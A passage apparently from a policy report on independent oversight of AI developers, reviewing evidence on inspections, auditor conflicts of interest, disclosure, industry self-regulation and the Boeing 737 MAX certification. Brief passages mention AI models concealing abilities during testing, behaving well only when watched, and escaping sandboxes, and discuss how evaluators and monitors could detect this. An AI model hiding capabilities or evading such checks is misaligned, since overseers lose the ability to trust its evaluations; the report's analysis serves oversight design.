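Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study more cautiously and rated its causal evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result credible, but they could still have differed in ways the data do not show.

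The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which they could see the whole lottery used to select workplaces for inspection. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, the study covered 13,251 workplaces. Selection for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over about four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result this large about 7% of the time, so the finding narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The 3% figure probably understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors never reached about 20% of the selected workplaces and visited 24% of the unselected ones within three years. The study found no significant effect on business, good or bad.

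The published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the estimated size of the benefit depends on the method used. The paper also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. A law that triggers inspections of AI developers would likewise need a condition that sends inspectors to the right places.

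### Whether people paid by one side can judge neutrally

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied whether working for one side distorts the judgment of people who are trying to be fair. This problem is less visible than that of an auditor who invents a pollution reading and presumably knows it is false.

Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. No real client or money was involved, and the consent form told participants that the study was about auditor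 bias. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public were split into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each side. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters their own estimates of the company's value. They earned a bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers gave an average estimate of $17.6 million, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

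The bias did not differ significantly between advisers who earned a flat fee, those who shared in the client's result and those who hoped for future business, although Moore and colleagues had expected it to grow with the adviser's financial stake. But with 56 advisers across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

In a third experiment, with another 112 people, the experimenters paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well the advisers knew their clients. The sellers' advisers again made higher private estimates, $16.5 million against $11.3 million for the buyers' advisers. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant. When offered a bet on accuracy, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were.

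None of these participants risked a lawsuit or a ruined career, and those risks might make real professionals more careful. Some may also have repeated their public advice in private just to be consistent. Moore and colleagues accepted that possibility but thought working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly.

Incentives mattered far more in Gujarat than in these experiments, perhaps because the tasks differed. A pollution reading leaves little room for honest error, so an auditor who misreports it usually knows it is false and will respond to the risk of being caught. The value of a company is a matter of opinion, so a biased adviser can sincerely believe their own valuation. AI developers' safety staff do both kinds of work. They can record a test score correctly and still be too optimistic about what it implies. A flat salary would not necessarily correct that optimism,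 and Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it.

### Disclosing the conflict

A simpler remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest without removing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can backfire. In their experiment, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from better-informed advisers. The guessers earned more for accuracy, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the guess was high. The experiment involved 146 students and six jars, according to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*.

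When the guessers knew about the conflict, the advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, guessers who knew about the conflict guessed higher than those who did not. Cain and colleagues proposed that advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect, and may feel less obliged to be fair once their clients have been warned. They examined both explanations in further studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

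People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In an experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction. The warnings had no significant effect.

Disclosure reduced bias in some other experiments. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when advisers could build a reputation and clients received feedback, and Church and Kuang found it when clients could punish bad advice. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) objected that these advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so bad advice was a provable lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically punished bad advice whenever a client asked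 for sanctions. Cain co-wrote the original study and so has a stake in this dispute, but Church and Kuang also acknowledged that their penalties were unusually certain.

Reputation does not always solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, with advisers who cared about their reputations. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Across six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it. Cain and Banker explain that rejecting the advice can look like an accusation, and that the pressure eases when people can decline in private.

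These studies suggest that disclosure works best when someone can later prove that the advice was bad and penalise the adviser. Regulators who learn that an AI evaluator has a financial tie to a developer would often be unable to prove that the evaluation was bad, and would still have to guess how much to discount it.

### What transfers to AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how commercial pressure affects people who evaluate AI or work on AI safety. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns private bodies that would check AI developers, calls for research on how conflicts of interest affect evaluators' judgment. The closest experiment is *The Missing Red Line* (2026), which tests AI models. It puts them in 32 situations, such as selling food supplements that could react badly with a customer's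 medicine, and applies five levels of pressure to put sales first. Another model then scores whether they protected the customer. This approach could help test the automated monitors that developers use, but it cannot show how an employee would behave when a safety finding threatens a launch.

The Gujarat reform transfers most easily to claims that a second team can check. Outsiders could rerun a random fifth of a developer's safety tests, try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, or count how many training runs had working monitors. A regulator could then pay auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, because it could compare their answers with the correct ones.

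Hidden dangers are harder to detect. If a model conceals an ability during testing, a second evaluator who uses the same tests will probably miss it, and the evaluators' agreement will look like accuracy. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever is in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could give evaluators a model with a planted flaw. This would show whether they find and report known kinds of flaw, but not whether they would notice a kind nobody had thought of.

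Researchers also cannot use accident counts to settle whether oversight of AI prevents disasters, in the way they could use injury claims for workplaces. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year and inspections halve it. By the standard formula, a study would need about 4,700 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten developers, half of them inspected, that would take more than 900 years. Researchers would have to study near misses and broken safeguards instead, and developers control most records of them.

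Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all used standard methods. Evaluating an advanced AI system takes rarer skills and a long time learning how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year for complex fields such as financial auditing, but longer assignments would also give auditors more time to grow attached to the client.

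Evaluators also need to be able to say that they do not know. In Gujarat, an auditor who had taken no proper readings could file a number just below the limit, and the plant would pass. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that AI evaluators be free to report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

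## Statistical studies of industries that check themselves

Researchers study how self-checking works across an industry by comparing companies that joined a programme, faced more rivals or changed owners with companies that did not. They rely on these comparisons because nobody has randomly assigned companies to police themselves or face a regulator. The comparisons can cover thousands of firms over many years, but the firms usually chose their own group. A company may join a safety programme because it is already careful or because it has a poor record to hide, and either reason distorts a simple comparison.

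### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how loosely the programme bound its members. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution levels. Each firm chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes but had never done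 so.

King and Lenox used the figures on toxic releases that American factories must report to the government. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that joined the programme were dirtier than their peers at the start and then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives no sign that the programme helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

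The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members misses part of the programme's effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their emissions look higher by comparison.

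In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed the problem that firms choose whether to join. They looked for influences that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but that pressure should not otherwise change what the Louisiana plant emits.

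They finally estimated, from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee, and only some of its calculations showed an increase in air pollution per employee, of 7–9%. The size of the estimated harm evidently depends on the data and method. The approach also assumes that a company learns nothing from cleaning up one plant that would make its other plants cheaper to clean. However, neither research team found that membership reduced pollution.

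### The same programme and accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. Plants whose firms belonged to the self-regulation programme had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but firms with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a firm's toxic releases that federal law already required it to cut. A firm with a high share could join at little extra cost, and they argue that this share has no direct effect on accidents. With this method, they estimated that membership reduced the accident rate at member plants from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%.

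The true benefit was probably much smaller. The estimate rests on 304 accidents and is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. It also implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as the others. The estimated fall in accidents linked to process safety or to the programme's own codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the fall for all accidents, even though the total includes these accidents. When the researchers matched member plants with similar non-members, they found a fall of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

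Even a modest effect on accidents would contrast with the results for pollution, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible explanation. An accident exposes a firm to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and workers also want a safe plant. Managers can often prevent accidents cheaply by being more attentive. Reducing pollution usually requires new equipment, and because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, a firm that spent the money might gain nothing.

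Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry, and that this harm shrank after the companies formed their self-regulatory body. The harm may have shrunk because outsiders had learned to tell careful firms from careless ones, or because membership protected every member, careful or not. King and Lenox had warned of such a "smoke screen", in which a common code makes firms look alike and a poor performer can point to its membership after something goes wrong.

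From 2005 the association required members to have outsiders certify their management practices. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed small benefits. But a certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing pollution without confirming that pollution is falling. A reviewer of an AI developer could likewise certify that the company has a process for approving training runs without learning whether its containment works.

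### Checkers who compete for customers

New York State requires cars to pass emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out on its behalf. Drivers choose which garage to use. Because the state fixes the price of a test, a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and a driver who left also took away repair work that might be worth more than $2,000 a year.

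Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. After they adjusted for mileage, age, model and area, each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional garage turned more than one in every hundred failures into a pass.

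The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates and did not see anyone cheat. Garages also choose where to open, so areas with many garages may differ in ways the data do not capture. Three further patterns make cheating the most likely explanation:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby.
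- A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's stored error codes, and the rules made this trick easier for cars built before 2001. Extra rivals raised the pass rate for those cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
- Garages in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and a high risk of closing.

The state was not ignoring the problem. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

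Competition does not always have this effect. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reported that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. The difference probably depends on who benefits from a lapse. An injured worker costs the employer money, whereas a false pass benefits both the driver and the garage but harms people who breathe the exhaust. AI developers that can choose their evaluators are in the same position as the driver. Having more evaluators to choose from increases the pressure on each to be lenient, unless someone else assigns them, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

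### Who pays for a bond rating

A bond rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid the agencies for ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

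The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It cut the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for borrowers who probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, so a general change in S&P's methods is a less likely cause. However, the study covers only one change at one agency.

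Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. The proposed reason is that borrowers share confidential information with agencies they have contracts with. If S&P had previously been too pessimistic because it lacked information, getting more could explain the higher ratings.

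Both effects could have been present, because a paying client can give a rating agency better information and also pressure it. The balance may have shifted as the market changed. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government for contributing to the financial crisis by inflating the ratings of mortgage securities. AI evaluators with confidential access face a similar tradeoff. Cutting all ties to the developer could deprive them of information they need, so an outside rule would have to guarantee their access.

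### Research paid for by its sponsor

Drug companies fund many of the trials that test their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies that compared these trials with independently funded ones. Trials funded by the maker of a drug or medical device were more likely to find that it worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, with a risk ratio of 1.34, and their conclusions agreed less often with their results.

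Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as other trials on most standard measures of quality, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A company can run a sound trial and still bias the result in advance, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competing drug. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished.

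The risk ratios cannot show how much of the gap comes from such choices. Companies may pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work, in which case some of the gap would be real. The ratios compare different trials of different products, and nobody can observe what an independent team would have found in each sponsor's place.

AI developers make similar choices when they test their own models. They decide which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to bring them out and which earlier model to compare against. An auditor who reruns the chosen test would confirm the score without correcting any of those decisions. Outside reviewers therefore need a say in the design of a test before anyone sees the results.

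### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned nearly all American nuclear plants, and state regulators let them recover approved costs from their customers. After several states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities transferred about half the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would save money on safety.

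In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes at reactors that utilities gave up with changes at those they kept. She looked at several warning signs that the federal regulator records, including unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' exposure to radiation. She found no evidence that safety had deteriorated at the reactors utilities gave up, and some measures may have improved. Those reactors also produced more electricity.

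Many everyday decisions that improved safety also increased profit. An owner that sells power at market prices earns nothing from a reactor while it is shut down. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses almost $1 million in revenue each day it is idle, so maintenance that prevents a fault can quickly pay for itself. A utility that could pass its costs to customers had less to gain from preventing shutdowns.

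The new owners also operated under close outside supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor shut down, and the industry runs its own peer reviews. If a major accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, federal law makes all reactor owners share the excess, up to a limit, so each has a stake in the others' safety.

Hausman's comparison cannot show how the two groups differ in their risk of a catastrophic accident, because no reactor in either group had one. An owner could do better on Hausman's measures by reducing small faults while neglecting a precaution that matters once in a thousand years. Both groups also faced the same federal regulator, so the study cannot show how profit-seeking owners would have behaved without one. It does undermine the claim that stronger commercial motives always make a dangerous industry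 less safe.

### When self-checking did better

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep their promises to police themselves. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had used a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

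Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. Those with a history of poor compliance were less likely to, which casts doubt on self-regulation as a way to reform the worst performers. Facilities were also more likely to keep commitments made without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that promises reform to escape a penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. Regular inspection of everyone, by contrast, assures a willing company that its rivals must comply too. However, the facilities chose whether and when to make these commitments, so those that made them freely may have been better managed to begin with.

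Penalties still matter. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989), a study of 6,842 American manufacturing plants, predicted that a 10% increase in workplace inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. King argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes combine clear, impartial evaluation with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. The disappointing results of outside certification in Responsible Care suggest that evaluation achieves little when it covers only procedures and has no consequences.

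The cases differ in who suffered from a lapse, what outsiders could measure and who could impose a penalty.

| Activity | Who suffered from a lapse | What outsiders could measure | Who could impose a penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution under Responsible Care | Mainly people near the plants | Emissions, as reported by the plants | The association, which never expelled anyone; regulators for some chemicals | No improvement, possibly harm |
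| Accidents under Responsible Care | Workers, neighbours and the firm | Deaths and hospital cases | Workplace regulators and courts | Probably some early benefit |
| Emissions tests | People breathing the exhaust | Pass rates, but seldom a false pass | The state | More leniency where garages had more rivals |
| Nuclear plants after sale | The owner for shutdowns, the public for a disaster | Frequent small failures | A regulator that could close the plant | No sign of decline |

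Measurement alone was not enough. Chemical firms reported their emissions every year, yet members of Responsible Care did no better than nonmembers. The threat of a penalty did not stop New York's garages from giving false passes, because individual false passes were hard to detect. Results were better where a firm lost money from its own lapses and a regulator could also detect and punish them. Four cases cannot prove a general rule, but this pattern is consistent with what Short and Toffel found across many more facilities.

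### Which conditions hold for AI developers

**Losses that fall on the firm.** This condition holds for some safety-critical design choices but not others. A developer loses business when its model deletes a customer's files, and loses its most valuable asset when thieves steal a model, so it has commercial reasons to prevent both. But an escaped model can harm someone else, as it did Hugging Face, and the damage may exceed what the developer could pay.

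Commercial incentives reward some parts of alignment training more than others. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions or invents facts, so developers profit from fixing these failures. Customers cannot easily tell when a model behaves well only while someone is watching, and a developer gains little revenue from looking for that problem. Responsible Care suggests that a company could be good at fixing the failures customers notice and still be bad at looking for the ones they don't.

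Outsiders know much less about AI developers than King and Lenox knew about chemical plants. American law required plants to report their releases of the same listed chemicals every year, so King and Lenox could compare members of the industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members. No equivalent record exists of failed sandboxes, unmonitored training runs or ignored alarms at AI companies. Regulators could create one for containment, because an unauthorised connection to the internet is an event that people can define and count. They would have to allow for careful companies reporting more, which is also a problem with the chemical figures. Value learning has no event that is as easy to count.

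A credible sanction needs a detectable violation and someone outside the company who can act on it. At OpenAI, only the company's own leaders can stop a training run, and customers seldom learn about a weak safeguard that caused no harm. A dangerous training run may also be over before anyone outside the company knows about it, whereas a nuclear inspector can close a plant when warning signs accumulate.

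Developers share an interest in each other's safety. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observed that a failure of self-regulation often harms the whole industry. A serious accident at one AI company could bring stricter rules and public hostility to all of them. There are also few leading developers, and King and Lenox explain that cooperation is easier in a small group, where a few large members may find it worthwhile to contribute more than their share.

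But it is risky to rely on companies' shared reputation to make them act safely. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies had organised to protect the industry's image, and that a trade association can do this by changing what people think without reducing the pollution. An association of AI developers could likewise protect its industry's image through publicity or through safer systems, and publicity would usually cost less.

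## Accident investigations in aviation, oil and nuclear power

Accident investigators can demand emails and test records and question the people involved, so they can often find out how a particular warning failed to change a decision. Statistical comparisons rarely show this, though they can show that firms which check themselves often do no better than others. The fullest record of this kind of investigation concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner for which Boeing made many safety decisions on its regulator's behalf. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is accusing, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's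 documents.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it in the United States. The FAA has delegated parts of this work for more than 50 years because its staff is small and manufacturers' engineers know their products best. Other countries' regulators do the same. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturer, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

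In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company run a unit of its own employees to check designs against the FAA's rules. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them, although their duty was to represent the FAA. They also had to go through Boeing managers and senior advisers to reach the FAA's specialists. This spared the FAA many routine enquiries, but an international review that the agency commissioned found that it also stopped people from raising concerns freely.

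The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. Each engineer therefore had to oversee more than 60 Boeing representatives as well as do their own certification work.

The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood designs and to keep new or safety-critical ones for itself, but it kept less and less over the course of the 737 MAX project. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, whose figures the House committee cites, found that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The *Official Report* (2020) of the Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes, gives the starting figure as 35 of 93 (38%). The panel explained that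 the division changed as the FAA grew more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work, though much of that confidence rested on information from Boeing.

### How MCAS gained power

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to update the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up too far. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor gave a high reading for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

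Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls. The 737 MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. To stop it, pilots had to recognise the problem and cut electrical power to the stabiliser.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing treated this reaction as unusually slow and assumed in its documents that pilots would typically respond in about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. It therefore rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and did not require a second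 sensor. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the representatives acting for the FAA knew about it, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the software. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.

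Boeing later replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had described it as new. The House committee accepts that the FAA received such information, but says it arrived in pieces and went to separate offices. According to the Inspector General, Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a change to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely.

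Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

In December 2015, one of the representatives asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing kept the single sensor, and nobody passed the question to the FAA.

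In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly there when close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. This was the most obvious time to repeat the hazard analysis, because the earlier one had covered a much weaker version of the software. Boeing did not reassess what would happen if one or more parts failed.

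Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, and the head of the 737 MAX programme approved the MCAS redesign. Teal later told investigators he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on engineers who did not formally report to him. A few hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

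On a test flight in June 2016, the MCAS software repeatedly worked against a pilot who was trying to adjust the aircraft's trim. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot who fought the software could end up badly out of trim. When another employee asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing made minor adjustments, and again nobody told the FAA.

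The FAA initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. The international review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the expansion of MCAS. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the expanded software operate during test flights. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

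In October 2018, the day before the first 737 MAX crash, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

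Regulators and Boeing now had evidence from an accident, but Boeing's first bulletin to pilots and the FAA's emergency order, issued on 6 and 7 November, did not mention MCAS. Boeing did not explain the system to airlines until 10 November. An FAA analysis in December estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

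### Why the warnings stayed inside Boeing

Boeing's engineers had the superior knowledge that justifies delegation. Years before the crashes, they identified the risks of slow pilot response, reliance on a single sensor and repeated activation. But they had no duty to report a concern if the design broke no specific rule, and their colleagues could settle it with a short reply. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority to refuse the certificate, but much of the real authority lay with the people who decided what to tell the FAA.

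OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for training runs require a team to answer a colleague's written objections. Boeing's engineers also received answers, and at least one was wrong. This requirement protects people only if someone competent and independent judges the answer. AI developers can repeat the mistake of March 2016, for example by approving a sandbox for one model and using it for a more capable one without redoing the analysis.

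In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the engineering representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA questioned Boeing staff between May and July 2021. Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, but it was unclear how many people the agency had interviewed. Boeing responded that it took the matter very seriously and was working to protect the representatives' independence.

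The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) describes the same 35% as voicing "concerns of undue influence" and says that the FAA interviewed 32 Boeing staff. If those 32 were the whole survey, the figure represents about 11 people, although 11 out of 32 is 34%. Even if the FAA had chosen them at random, the true share among Boeing's roughly 1,400 representatives could have been anywhere from about 20% to 52%. The FAA treated the result as a reason to look further and planned an anonymous survey of all the representatives.

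The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, at least 50 times what it stood to lose on the Southwest contract. Fear of an accident should have made the company more cautious. But a company can weigh that cost only if the people making the decision believe an accident is likely, and the managers who approved the expansion did not know the main reasons to expect one. They saw the schedule every day, however, because the programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

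Boeing also left a known fault in a safeguard. The aircraft was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing realised that this alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. One of the FAA's representatives agreed to the delay. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft, and a manual it supplied to Lion Air a year later still described the alert as working. The alert was not officially critical to safety, but the FAA's approval of the design required it, so anyone who reviewed the design on paper would have assumed that the aircraft had a working alert.

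Moving a decision to the regulator does not help if the regulator defers to the company. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. According to the Senate committee, at least 13 FAA engineers, one pilot and four managers objected to how the agency assessed the 737 MAX's rudder controls. A former FAA engineer told the Senate committee that a colleague had warned of fire from the 787's lithium-ion battery and proposed a steel enclosure. After battery fires grounded the aircraft in 2013, the FAA required such an enclosure.

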